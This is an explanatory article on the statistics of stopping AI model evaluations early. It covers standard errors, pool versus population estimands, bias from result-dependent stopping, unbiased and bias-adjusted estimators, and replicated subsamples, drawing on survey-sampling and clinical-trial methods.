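# Stopping AI evaluation runs early and keeping the estimates valid

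## What an evaluation estimates and how it can be stopped early

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of tasks, scoring what it does, and reporting a number, such as the share of tasks it completed. Stopping early means ending the evaluation before every planned task, repetition or human score is in. Evaluators do this because they have run out of money or time, or because the result already looks clear. Stopping early is more tempting when tests are expensive, and some tests of the newest models now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to *Optimal stopping* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests such models.

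Two older bodies of statistical theory apply to stopping an AI evaluation early, provided the evaluator can say what the score estimates and what made the run stop. One, from survey sampling, covers how to learn about a whole population from a part of it. The other comes from Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University, who worked out during the Second World War how a factory inspector could examine goods one after another and stop once the answer was clear.

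### One run and its vocabulary

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chat model gives a safe answer to questions about mixing medicines. The model answers each of 1,000 prompts five times, because it picks its words partly at random and may give both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. A pharmacist marks each of the 5,000 answers safe or unsafe, which takes about 167 hours at two minutes per answer.

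Each prompt is an *item*, and each answer to it is an *attempt*. The 1,000 prompts form the *pool*, the finite set of items the evaluation could use. An *evaluation run* is the whole process of testing one model. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the score should estimate, which here could be the model's chance of a safe answer, averaged over the pool.

Now the pharmacist has to leave after marking one answer each to 200 prompts, picked at random, and 140 of the answers were safe. The estimate is 70%. A different random 200 would have given a slightly different figure, and the *standard error* measures how widely such figures would spread. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a score made of passes and fails, where p is the observed proportion and n the number of items with one attempt each:

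standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 ) ≈ 0.032

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 63.6% to 76.4%. The formula is approximate and works poorly when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1.

Bias and coverage describe the evaluation procedure rather than any one result. Suppose the company repeats the procedure many times, each time picking the prompts, running the model, deciding when to stop, and computing the score and its interval. *Bias* is the difference between the average of those scores and the true value. *Coverage* is the share of those intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Deciding when to stop is part of the procedure, so changing how the company decides can change the bias and coverage even if the formulas for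 the score and interval stay the same.

### The pool and the population behind it

A score of 70% can estimate either the model's accuracy on these 1,000 prompts or its accuracy on the wider population of medicine questions from which the prompts came. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Plainer names are the *pool mean* and the *population mean*. The best estimate of both may be 70%, but the error bars differ.

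In the simplest case, the company keeps one answer per prompt, so the pharmacist has a pool of 1,000 answers, each with a fixed mark that is unknown until she reveals it. She never marks the same answer twice, so she is *sampling without replacement*. Each mark leaves one fewer unknown, and none remain after the last. The formula above ignores this, so statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by the *finite population correction*, 1 − n/N, where N is the size of the pool. With 200 of the 1,000 answers marked, the factor is 0.8, and the standard error for the pool falls from 3.2 points to 2.9. With 900 marked, the factor is 0.1, and the correction narrows the 95% interval from three points either side to less than one. *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) repeats the textbook advice to apply the correction once the sample reaches a tenth of the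 pool.

The correction does not apply to the population mean. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the uncertainty into a part that comes from having seen only some of the pool and a part that comes from the pool itself being a sample. After 200 marks in the example, the unseen part of the pool contributes 8.4 squared percentage points to the variance and the pool's limited size contributes 2.1. The total is 10.5, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Further marking reduces only the first part, so the estimate of the population mean still has a standard error of about 1.4 points after the pharmacist has marked all 1,000 answers. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for stopping language-model evaluations early, warns that a run aimed at the population can use up its whole pool before it reaches the requested precision.

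The choice between the two is debatable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the pool alone is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems, because evaluators usually care about the ability behind the questions. Miller likewise treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from an unseen population. But few pools are drawn at random. People write the items they can think of or collect the ones that are easy to find, so the population is partly invented for the analysis. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, leaves the decision to the evaluator, who should state the chosen target explicitly. It also shows that the choice can affect the conclusion, because two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

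The obvious way to check a run that was stopped early is to see whether it agrees with the full run, and AISI suggests such a check to new users of its stopping software. The check is sensible, but it can tempt evaluators to focus on performance on the item pool. The full run used the same items, so agreement with it is no evidence about performance on other items.

### Repeats and items

So far each prompt had one fixed mark. In the planned run the model answers every prompt afresh five times, and this brings in a second source of chance. *Item variance* is the spread of the true success rates across items: some prompts are hard and some easy. *Repeat variance* is the spread of outcomes when the model tries the same item again, averaged over items. For a run with n items and R attempts on each, the variance of the score as an estimate of the population mean is

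( item variance + repeat variance / R ) / n

Only the repeat variance is divided by R, so more attempts per item shrink that part towards zero. They don't reduce the item variance part, which is divided only by the number of items. If the company has only 200 prompts, it could collect a million answers to each and learn almost perfectly how the model does on those 200, but very little about whether those prompts were easier than usual.

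For the pool mean, the finite population correction shrinks the item part only. A run that covers the whole pool therefore has no item uncertainty left, while the repeat variance remains, divided by the total number of attempts. Miller works through a case in which the items' success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that item variance is 1/12 and repeat variance 1/6. Put into a pool of 1,000, his figures give these standard errors, in percentage points:

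| Items × attempts on each | Total attempts | Pool mean | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 500 × 2 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.42 |
| 200 × unlimited | unlimited | 1.83 | 2.04 |

A company that can run 1,000 attempts gets the best estimate of either target by making one attempt on every item. Even unlimited attempts on 200 items would give a worse estimate.

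A common mistake is to treat all 5,000 answers as independent and put n = 5,000 into the formula for a proportion. In this example that gives a standard error of 0.71 points, which is too small for the population and too large for the pool. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same error on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts, and an automatic judge checked the code. The naive interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

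Zhou and colleagues' data also show that repeats add little precision. The models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so another attempt would be informative on few of them. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most erratic one. The figure for Miller's evenly spread example is 42%, which overstates the benefit of repeats. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which limits the randomness in a model's choice of words. They caution that repeats would help more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

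Their main reason for repeating items at all is that one attempt per item cannot separate item variance from repeat variance. They therefore recommend a pilot of two or three attempts per item, then spending the rest of the budget on new items. More repeats become worthwhile when a new item costs several times as much as another attempt. In the pharmacist's case, the main expense is marking, and every attempt needs it, which favours new prompts.

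The advice changes when the estimand is the difference between two models that answered the same items. A hard item lowers both scores, so much of the item variance cancels in the subtraction. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that most of the remaining variance was usually repeat variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to repeats. Extra attempts at each item therefore make such comparisons considerably more precise.

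### Three places to stop

The company can save work by ending the whole run, by ending the repeats of one item, or by cutting off a single attempt.

Ending the whole run early leaves some items unanswered. If the prompts were sent in random order, the answered items are a random sample of the pool, and the formulas above apply with a smaller n, as long as the results did not influence when the run ended. If they were sent in file order, with the easy ones first, the score of a stopped run reflects only the items at the top of the file. AISI makes random order the main practical requirement for its stopping tool.

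Ending the repeats of one item early keeps that item in the score but bases its result on fewer attempts. The company might stop repeating a prompt after three safe answers in a row and use the saved attempts elsewhere. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page in the manual for the institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists this among the common uses of its skipping function. When items have different numbers of attempts, averaging over items and averaging over attempts can give different results. Suppose the model answers one prompt safely in both of two attempts, and another prompt safely in five attempts out of ten. Averaging the two items gives 75%. Pooling the twelve attempts gives 58%, because the item with more attempts counts for more. The pooled figure is therefore the wrong estimate if the estimand is a mean over items.

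Evaluators cut off single attempts mostly when testing agents, which are models that work through a long task in many steps and can get stuck. A limit on time, tokens or money ends the attempt before its outcome is known. AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect still scores such an attempt, nearly always as incorrect. The score then measures success within the limit, which may not be what the evaluator meant to estimate.

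### Whether the results had a say

At each of these levels, the reason for stopping matters more than the amount of work left undone. An evaluator uses a *stopping rule* to decide, from what they have seen so far, whether to continue collecting data. The rule may ignore the results, as in "stop after 200 prompts", or depend on them, as in "stop when the interval is narrower than five points". "Stop where the score will be highest" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can follow it without knowing later results. An evaluator who picks the most flattering cut-off from a finished log has not followed a stopping rule either.

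A stop is *result-independent* if the run would have ended at the same point whatever the answers had been. Fixing the number of items and repeats beforehand achieves this. AISI's Inspect has settings for both, and another that shuffles the items. The drawback of this common arrangement, as Pilditch describes in *Knowing When to Stop*, is that every item gets the same number of attempts even after the estimate has become precise. With a *result-dependent* stop, the answers so far determine how many more attempts to run, which can greatly reduce the total.

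Some budgets seem independent of the results but aren't. A cap of 1,000 attempts is safe, but a cap of 48 hours may not be if failed attempts take longer than successful ones. The attempts still running at the deadline are then disproportionately failures, so the finished ones make the model look better than it is. Stopping at a deadline also depends on the results if a manager would have extended it after a disappointing score.

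When the results influence when an evaluation stops, the textbook guarantees no longer hold. The average score over repetitions can differ from the true value, in a direction that depends on the stopping rule. The ordinary 95% interval is also no longer guaranteed to have 95% coverage, because that guarantee applies to a single interval computed at an endpoint chosen in advance. An evaluator who recomputes the interval after every batch and stops at the first one that looks good enough gives it many chances to miss the true value. *CELEUS* is designed to fix this problem.

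## How stopping on the results biases a score, and how to correct it

Two attempts are enough to show how stopping on the results biases a score. Suppose the company tests a single prompt, which the model answers safely half the time. If the first answer is safe, the company stops and reports 100%. If it is unsafe, the company makes a second and last attempt and reports the share of safe answers over both. The run can end in three ways:

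| Answers | Probability | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.5 | 100% |
| unsafe, safe | 0.25 | 50% |
| unsafe, unsafe | 0.25 | 0% |

The average reported score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 0% = 62.5%, so the bias is 12.5 percentage points. Each score accurately counts the answers the company saw, but the average is too high because a correct first answer ends the run at 100%, while a wrong one leads to a second attempt that can raise the score from 0% to 50%. For a true success rate p, the bias is p(1 − p)/2, which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

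Reversing the rule also reverses the bias, so a tester who stops at the first unsafe answer makes the model look worse than it is. If the company stops after an unsafe first answer and tries again after a safe one, the average score is 37.5%.

### Pooling many stopped runs

Now suppose 1,000 teams each carry out the original two-attempt run. About 500 stop after one attempt and 500 make two, making 1,500 attempts in total, of which about 750 produce safe answers. The average of the teams' scores is still 62.5%, but pooling all the attempts gives 750 safe answers out of 1,500, or 50%, which is correct.

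This follows from *Wald's identity*, which applies when attempts are independent and share the same success rate:

expected successes = success rate × expected attempts

In the example, 0.75 = 0.5 × 1.5. The proof in LibreTexts' *Random Stopping Trials* relies on the fact that whether the tenth attempt takes place depends only on the first nine, so it is independent of the tenth's result. Every attempt that takes place therefore has the usual chance of success, and the stopping rule changes only the number of attempts.

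The identity also requires the expected number of attempts to be finite. LibreTexts gives the example of a gambler who tosses a fair coin, wins or loses one unit each time, and leaves as soon as he is one unit ahead. He is certain to get ahead eventually, so he always leaves with a profit even though the average profit per toss is zero. The identity fails because his expected number of tosses is infinite. An evaluation with a cap on attempts can't have this problem.

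Pooling works because it weights each run by its length, so the short, lucky runs count for less. It needs a fair number of runs because the identity concerns the ratio of two averages, not the average of a ratio. The pooled score is still biased by 6.25 points with two of these runs and by about one point with ten.

The pool must also include the runs that stopped early. Discarding them as unreliable leaves only runs that began with an unsafe answer, and their scores average 25%. Medical statisticians have disagreed over the same issue when combining trials. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) reviews estimation in trials whose course can change with the results. It cites several authors who warn that ignoring early stopping can bias a combined estimate. It also cites Schou and colleagues, who argue that leaving out the trials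 that stopped early causes a substantial bias and that including them doesn't cause a large one.

Pooling fails when success rates differ across the items of an evaluation, as they usually do. Suppose the company applies the two-attempt rule to each of 1,000 prompts, and the model answers half of them safely 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The mean success rate over prompts is 50%. The easy prompts take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones 1.9, so the hard ones count for more in the pooled score, which is too low at about 39%. The average of the prompts' own scores is too high, at 54.5%.

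### The bias in a longer run

A bias of 12.5 points is extreme, because a single answer can end the run. Suppose instead that the pharmacist marks 100 answers and stops if at least 75 are safe. Otherwise she marks another 100. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being safe, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| Runs | Share of all runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 100 answers | 16% | 76.8% |
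| Continued to 200 answers | 84% | 69.3% |
| All | 100% | 70.6% |

The overall bias is 0.6 points, much less than the standard error of either kind of run. But scores from runs that stopped early are almost seven points too high on average. Statisticians call this *conditional bias*, because it averages only over runs that ended in a particular way, and they call the bias over all runs *unconditional*.

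Robertson and colleagues show the same pattern in trials with one interim look halfway through. An interim look is an analysis of the results before the planned end, at which the run may stop. Trials that stopped early for success overestimated the effect, especially when they were small. Trials that continued underestimated it by a smaller amount, and the overall bias was small but positive. They add that the largest overestimates come from trials that had little chance of stopping early.

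The bias can also affect scores that weren't used to decide when to stop. Robertson and colleagues quote US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance that warns of bias in any outcome correlated with the one that triggered the stop. For example, if the model's safe answers tend to be longer than its unsafe ones, the pharmacist's early-stopped runs will also overstate the average answer length.

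### Repeated looks and false alarms

Stopping on the results also makes the error bars unreliable. Suppose the previous model scored 70% and the company tests whether the new one differs at the 5% level, which amounts to checking whether the 95% interval excludes 70%. If the new model's true rate is also 70%, a single test at a fixed endpoint has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The company decides to test after every 200 answers, up to 1,000, and to stop at the first significant difference. It now has five chances of a false alarm, and if it stops on one, it won't collect the later answers that might have corrected it. If the five tests used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Because each test includes all the earlier answers, the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

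*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates the chance of a false alarm from repeated testing for binary, normal and exponential data. For normal data with equally spaced looks, the chance is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If the number of looks is unlimited, a false alarm is certain eventually.

Evaluators can check figures like these by simulation, without the theory. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated 10,000 repetitions for binary data, and nearly all the results matched the 1969 table to the first significant figure. The simulations took up to an hour on a laptop. The same method gives the false-alarm rate of any stopping rule simple enough to program.

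A stricter test at each look can keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing at the 1.07% level does this for ten looks. He also insisted that the trial protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

### Bias and coverage are separate faults

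The five-look test can have poor coverage even with almost no bias. It stops as readily for high scores as for low ones, so if the true rate is 70%, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel and the average score is close to 70%. But the interval excludes the true rate in every run that ends in a false alarm, so its coverage is about 86% instead of 95%.

A score can also be biased when its interval is valid. Testing at the 1.07% level means widening the interval from 1.96 to about 2.55 standard errors on either side of the score. Suppose the company takes ten looks with this wider interval and stops early only if the whole interval lies above 70%. The interval keeps at least 95% coverage, but the score is too high on average because only high scores end the run early.

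A biased score and an interval that is too narrow therefore need separate corrections, because widening the interval doesn't move the score at its centre and subtracting the bias from the score doesn't widen the interval. The corrections below adjust only the score.

### An unbiased estimate from counting paths

The first attempt always takes place, so its result alone is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. The same is true of the first 100 answers in the pharmacist's run. These estimates ignore all later results, but the Rao–Blackwell theorem shows how to improve them. It uses a *sufficient statistic*, which is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the success rate. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) explains that averaging an unbiased estimate over all the data sets with the same sufficient statistic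 keeps it unbiased and never increases its variance.

In a run of passes and fails, the sufficient statistic is the end point: the number of successes and failures when the run stopped. The evaluator lists every sequence of results, or path, that could have led to that end point under the stopping rule. All of them are equally likely, because each contains the same number of successes and failures. The estimate is the share of these paths that begin with a success:

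unbiased estimate = paths to the end point that begin with a success / all paths to the end point

If the number of attempts is fixed, this is the ordinary proportion. Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published the general result in 1946, and it holds for any rule that is certain to stop eventually. Bibbona and Rubba (2011), in *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation*, add that no other bounded estimate is unbiased if, at each number of attempts, the success counts at which the run continues form an unbroken range.

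In the two-attempt example, one safe and one unsafe answer must have come in the order unsafe, safe, because the company would have stopped if the first answer had been safe. No path to this end point begins with a success, so the unbiased estimate is 0%, even though half the answers were safe. The estimate is also 0% after two unsafe answers, and 100% after a safe first answer. It correctly averages 50%, but it can only be 0% or 100%.

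The results look more sensible in a longer run. Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, work through a rule that stops at three successes or five failures, whichever comes first. Two entries in their table are wrong, and with them the estimate would average 61% when the true rate is 50%. The correct values are:

| Successes, failures | All paths | Paths beginning with a success | Unbiased estimate | Ordinary proportion |
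|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 3, 3 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 43% |
| 2, 5 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 29% |
| 1, 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The correction lowers the scores of most runs that ended in success and raises the scores of most that ended in failure. Under this rule, it is the same as dropping the last attempt and taking the proportion of successes among the rest. The last attempt triggered the stop, so it had to be a success in the first five rows and a failure in the others. The earlier attempts could have come in any order. If the true rate is 50%, the ordinary proportion averages 55.3% and the unbiased estimate averages 50%.

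### Corrections that leave some bias

Other corrections reduce the bias without removing it. The *bias-adjusted mean*, which Whitehead proposed in 1986, subtracts the bias that the stopping rule causes. The bias depends on the unknown true rate, so the evaluator looks for the rate at which the expected score equals the observed one:

corrected rate + bias at the corrected rate = observed score

In the two-attempt example, the bias is p(1 − p)/2. Correcting an observed score of 50% therefore means solving p + p(1 − p)/2 = 0.5, which gives a rate of 38%. Scores of 0% and 100% don't change. Because half the runs end at 100%, the average estimate falls only from 62.5% to 59.5%, which removes about a quarter of the bias.

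If no formula for the bias exists, evaluators can estimate it by simulation. They program the stopping rule, assume that the observed score is the true rate, simulate the whole run many times, and subtract the average error from the observed score. In the example, an observed score of 50% would give a simulated bias of 12.5 points and a corrected score of 37.5%, almost the same as Whitehead's answer. Robertson and colleagues found that this approach, the *bootstrap*, has attracted relatively little research, but it works in much the same way for different stopping rules and designs. That makes it convenient for language model evaluations, where the stopping rule is often already in code.

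A *median-unbiased* estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To compute it, the evaluator finds the true rate that would put the observed result in the middle of the distribution of possible results. For the ending "unsafe, safe" in the example, a better result has probability p and the same result has probability p(1 − p). Adding half of the second probability to the first and setting the sum to 0.5 gives p + p(1 − p)/2 = 0.5. This is the same equation as before, so the estimate is again 38%. In longer runs, the two methods generally give different estimates.

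The difficulty with the median-unbiased estimate is that someone must decide which results count as better. Suppose one of the pharmacist's runs stopped early with 76 safe answers out of 100, and another finished with 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. The second run has the higher score, but Robertson and colleagues use an ordering that ranks the first higher because it crossed the boundary for stopping. The method is useful to evaluators who change their plans because it can work when the later stages of a run didn't follow a completely fixed rule, whereas exactly unbiased estimates require fixed boundaries.

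### When unbiasedness is worth its price

An unbiased estimate can still be further from the truth in a typical run. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, takes account of this because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. In the two-attempt example at a true rate of 50%, it compares as follows:

| Estimate | Values it can take | Bias | Mean squared error |
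|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proportion | 0%, 50%, 100% | 12.5 points | 0.1875 |
| Unbiased | 0%, 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bias-adjusted | 0%, 38%, 100% | 9.5 points | 0.191 |

The unbiased estimate has the largest error, because it is always wrong by 50 points. The ordinary proportion is exactly right a quarter of the time. It has a smaller error than the unbiased estimate when the true rate, which nobody knows in advance, is above 25%, and a larger error when the rate is below that.

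Under the rule that stops at three successes or five failures, the unbiased estimate has a lower mean squared error than the ordinary proportion when the true rate is 50% (0.059 against 0.067), but a higher one when it is 90% (0.028 against 0.018). Bibbona and Rubba had similarly mixed results when they simulated 10,000 random walks that ended on reaching a boundary. When the chance of a step towards the boundary was 40%, the ordinary estimate averaged 43.6% and had a larger error than the unbiased one. When the chance was 70%, it averaged 72.7% and had a slightly smaller error.

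The case for unbiasedness is much stronger when someone will average many stopped results. Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias untouched. If m prompts each follow the two-attempt rule and all have a true rate of 50%, the mean squared error of the average is

ordinary proportion: 0.0156 + 0.1719 / m

unbiased estimate: 0.25 / m

The two estimates have the same mean squared error at five prompts, and the unbiased estimate has the smaller error beyond that. With 1,000 prompts, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 12.6 points for the ordinary proportion and 1.6 points for the unbiased estimate. An evaluator who stops the repeats of each item early and then averages over items should therefore use an unbiased estimate for each item, even if the individual values look odd.

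This also works when prompts have different success rates. Each prompt's estimate is unbiased, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the mean success rate over prompts. With half the prompts at 90% and half at 10%, it averages 50%, whereas pooling gave 39%. In the two-attempt case, however, the unbiased estimate is the result of the first attempt and ignores the second. The company would have done better to use the second attempts on new prompts.

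If a single evaluation run won't be combined with others, a small bias may be acceptable in exchange for a smaller typical error. Robertson and colleagues found that in trials with interim looks, the unbiased estimate tends to have a larger mean squared error than both the ordinary and the bias-adjusted estimates. It also becomes laborious to compute with four or more looks.

### Which repetitions to average over

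An estimate that is unbiased over all runs can be badly biased among the runs that ended in a particular way. Grayling and Wason (2022), in *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, compared nine estimates in five trial settings and found that the one that was unbiased over all runs often had a large conditional bias. Some statisticians therefore prefer estimates that are unbiased among the runs that continued past the interim look.

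The choice can change the estimate completely. In the earlier example of a run that ended "unsafe, safe", the ordinary proportion is 50%, and the estimate that is unbiased over all runs is 0%. Among runs that went on to a second attempt, the first answer was always unsafe, so it carries no information and the unbiased estimate is the result of the second attempt, 100%. For runs that stopped after one attempt, no conditionally unbiased estimate exists, because they all have the same result whatever the true rate.

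The same disagreement can occur in milder form in real data. Robertson and colleagues use a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. At the interim look, the test statistic was 2.54, close to the 2.80 required to stop, and the trial continued. By the end, 42 of 143 patients on the extract and 21 of 134 on placebo had relief, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Whitehead's adjustment lowers this to about 13.3 points, and the estimate that is unbiased over all trials lowers it to about 12.8. The estimate that is unbiased among trials that continued raises it to about 17.2.

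The corrections go in opposite directions because they average over different trials. Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, so a correction that averages over all possible trials lowers the result. The trials that continue exclude those with the highest interim results, so their results are too low on average, and a correction that averages over only these trials raises them. A laboratory that reports every run has good reason to want no bias on average across all runs. A reader of a single report knows whether that run stopped early, and may care more about the bias among runs that did the same.

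Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer the conditional estimates but acknowledge that statisticians have reached no consensus. They more firmly advise choosing the method before the trial starts, writing it into the analysis plan, and preferring an unbiased or bias-reduced estimate where one is available. The FDA also asks for methods to be chosen in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator could pick between 12.8 and 17.2 after seeing both, which would introduce a new bias.

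Few trials follow this advice. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 68 trials with interim looks in leading medical journals. Of the 46 that stopped early, only three disclosed any correction for bias. Some researchers consider the bias too small to matter in such trials. Others, such as Anscombe in *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963), reject judging a result by imagined repetitions of the experiment. The pharmacist's 0.6 points would support the first view if the same readers saw both early-stopped and late-stopped runs, but readers who saw only early-stopped runs would see an average of 76.8%.

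## Arranging the work in replicated subsamples

A run stopped early can give a wrong score even if nobody looked at the results, because the items finished by then may differ from the rest of the pool. An evaluator can prevent this by splitting the pool into small random samples, each with the same mix of items as the whole, and finishing them one at a time.

### When the finished work is not typical

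Suppose a company tests an agent on 1,000 tasks. Half of them take the agent one hour, and it succeeds at 80% of these. The other half take eight hours, and it succeeds at 20%, so its true success rate is 50%. If the company starts every task at once and checks after two hours, only the short tasks have finished, and the measured success rate is 80%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so the estimate looks precise although it is 30 points too high.

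Shuffling the tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose the company shuffles them and runs 100 at a time, starting the next task whenever one ends. After two hours, about 75 attempts have finished, all of them short, and the score is again 80%. Long tasks begin to finish at hour eight, but short ones are still overrepresented among the finished attempts after a full day, and the score is still about 55%. This is *completion-order bias*, which occurs when quick results arrive first and differ from slow ones.

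Human raters can cause the same bias. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers about mixing medicines are short and 5% of them are unsafe, while the other 400 are long and 20% are unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is 11%. If several pharmacists pick answers from a shared list and mark the short ones first, the estimate after 600 answers is 5%.

Starting the items in random order removes the bias from stopping partway through a sorted file. For example, if the success rate falls evenly from 100% at the top of the file to 0% at the bottom, the first 600 of 1,000 items average 70%, while the whole file averages 50%. Random order doesn't remove the bias from slow tasks or from raters' choice of items, because in those cases the items finish in a different order from the one in which they were listed.

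### Dealing the pool into replicates

The remedy needs a random order and a rule about what counts as finished. Suppose the company has one answer to each of its 1,000 prompts, and that 400 prompts concern painkillers, 300 blood pressure drugs, 200 antidepressants and 100 children's doses. Groups like these are *strata*. The company then takes these steps:

1. Shuffle the answers within each stratum.
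2. Deal each stratum into ten piles, as if dealing cards, so that every pile gets 40, 30, 20 and 10 answers from the four strata.
3. Shuffle each pile to mix the topics.
4. Open one pile and finish every item and every rating in it.
5. Open the next pile, and continue until the time or money runs out.

Each pile is a *replicated subsample*, or *replicate*, one of several small samples drawn by the same random design. Each replicate can give an estimate of the whole pool by itself. However many replicates the company finishes, the marked answers have the same mix of topics as the pool and are chosen at random within each topic. If a stratum doesn't divide evenly by ten, the company can deal the next stratum starting from where the last one ended, so that pile sizes differ by at most one item.

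To keep machines from sitting idle, the company can start the next replicate while the last tasks of the current one are still running, as long as it counts replicates in the order it started them. If replicate 3 finishes before replicate 2, the company has to wait for replicate 2 before counting replicate 3, since otherwise the quickest replicates would count first. In the agent example, the company gets no score until hour eight however it arranges the work, because half the tasks in the pool take eight hours.

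Some pools contain families of items, such as five wordings of one question. If the target is the population mean, each family should go entirely into one replicate. Spreading a family over several replicates makes them too similar, so the standard error computed from their differences is too small.

Stratifying can also make the score more precise, because differences between strata no longer add to its variance. In the agent example, individual results have a variance of 0.25 across the whole pool but 0.16 within each half. Dividing the tasks by length before dealing them into subsamples therefore cuts the standard error by a fifth.

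Fogliato, Patil and colleagues measured this gain for image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They grouped images into strata by how likely the classifier seemed to be right. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. On a collection of car pictures it needed about a fifth as many, and on another collection it saved nothing. The saving depends on how well the evaluator can predict the model's mistakes.

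Fogliato and colleagues also tested *Neyman allocation*, which takes more items from the strata where results vary most. It can be even more precise, but it can do worse than simple random sampling if the evaluator misjudges the variation. Dealing items in proportion to stratum size avoids that risk and keeps the score a plain average of the finished items.

An evaluator may know how common each topic is without having labelled the individual prompts. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs*, a 1959 paper by the survey statistician W. Edwards Deming, has a plan for this case. The evaluator sets a quota for each stratum, draws items one by one, classifies each, and discards it if its stratum's quota is already full. This avoids having to label the whole pool.

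### Origins in crop and inventory surveys

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed this kind of design in crop surveys during the 1930s and 1940s. *On large-scale sample surveys* (Mahalanobis, 1944) describes a survey of jute fields across 60,000 square miles of Bengal. The survey had a margin of error of about 2% and cost a fifteenth as much as a complete census that an official agency carried out the same year.

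*A Short Prehistory of the Bootstrap* (Hall, 2003) describes Mahalanobis's later survey of cereal crops in Bihar, which used what he called *interpenetrating subsamples*. He divided each district into zones of about 50 square miles and measured crops on four-acre plots. He split each zone's plots into two equal batches and placed each batch at random across the whole zone, independently of the other. Different groups of investigators visited the two batches. Each batch gave its own estimate of the crop, and Mahalanobis wrote that the difference between the estimates "immediately supplies a good idea of the effective margin of error". He considered calling the method a double sample but feared that administrators would think it doubled the cost.

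Deming (1963), in *On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs*, credits Mahalanobis with the idea of replicated subsamples and John Tukey with a simplified version, which Deming used after Tukey showed it to him in 1949. Deming (1961), in *Design of a Replicated Sample to Measure the Change in Value*, uses replicated subsamples to estimate how much the value of a manufacturer's stock of about 20,000 parts had changed in a year. He valued all 395 of the most expensive parts, divided the rest into three strata by value, and drew ten subsamples from each stratum. This gave him ten estimates of the change, from $850,000 to $1,288,000, with an average of about $1,086,000.

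Within each stratum, Deming chose a random starting point for each subsample and took parts at regular intervals down the list. Evaluators who run every tenth item in a file do much the same, usually with a single starting point. The US National Center for Health Statistics' *Replication* (1966) warns that one such sample gives a valid standard error only under assumptions about the order of the list. Several such samples with different random starts give a valid standard error without those assumptions.

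### The standard error from replicate means

The replicates supply a standard error because each is an independent attempt to measure the same thing. If they agree closely, a different random deal would probably have given much the same average. Let k be the number of finished replicates, all of the same size. The score is the average of their means, and its standard error is

standard error = √( sum of squared deviations of the replicate means from their average / ( k(k − 1) ) )

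To see where the divisor comes from, suppose the k replicate means are independent and each has an unknown variance V. Their average then has variance V/k. The squared deviations from that average have an expected sum of (k − 1)V rather than kV, because the replicate means lie closer to their own average than to the true value. Dividing the sum by k − 1 therefore estimates V, and dividing again by k estimates the variance of the average.

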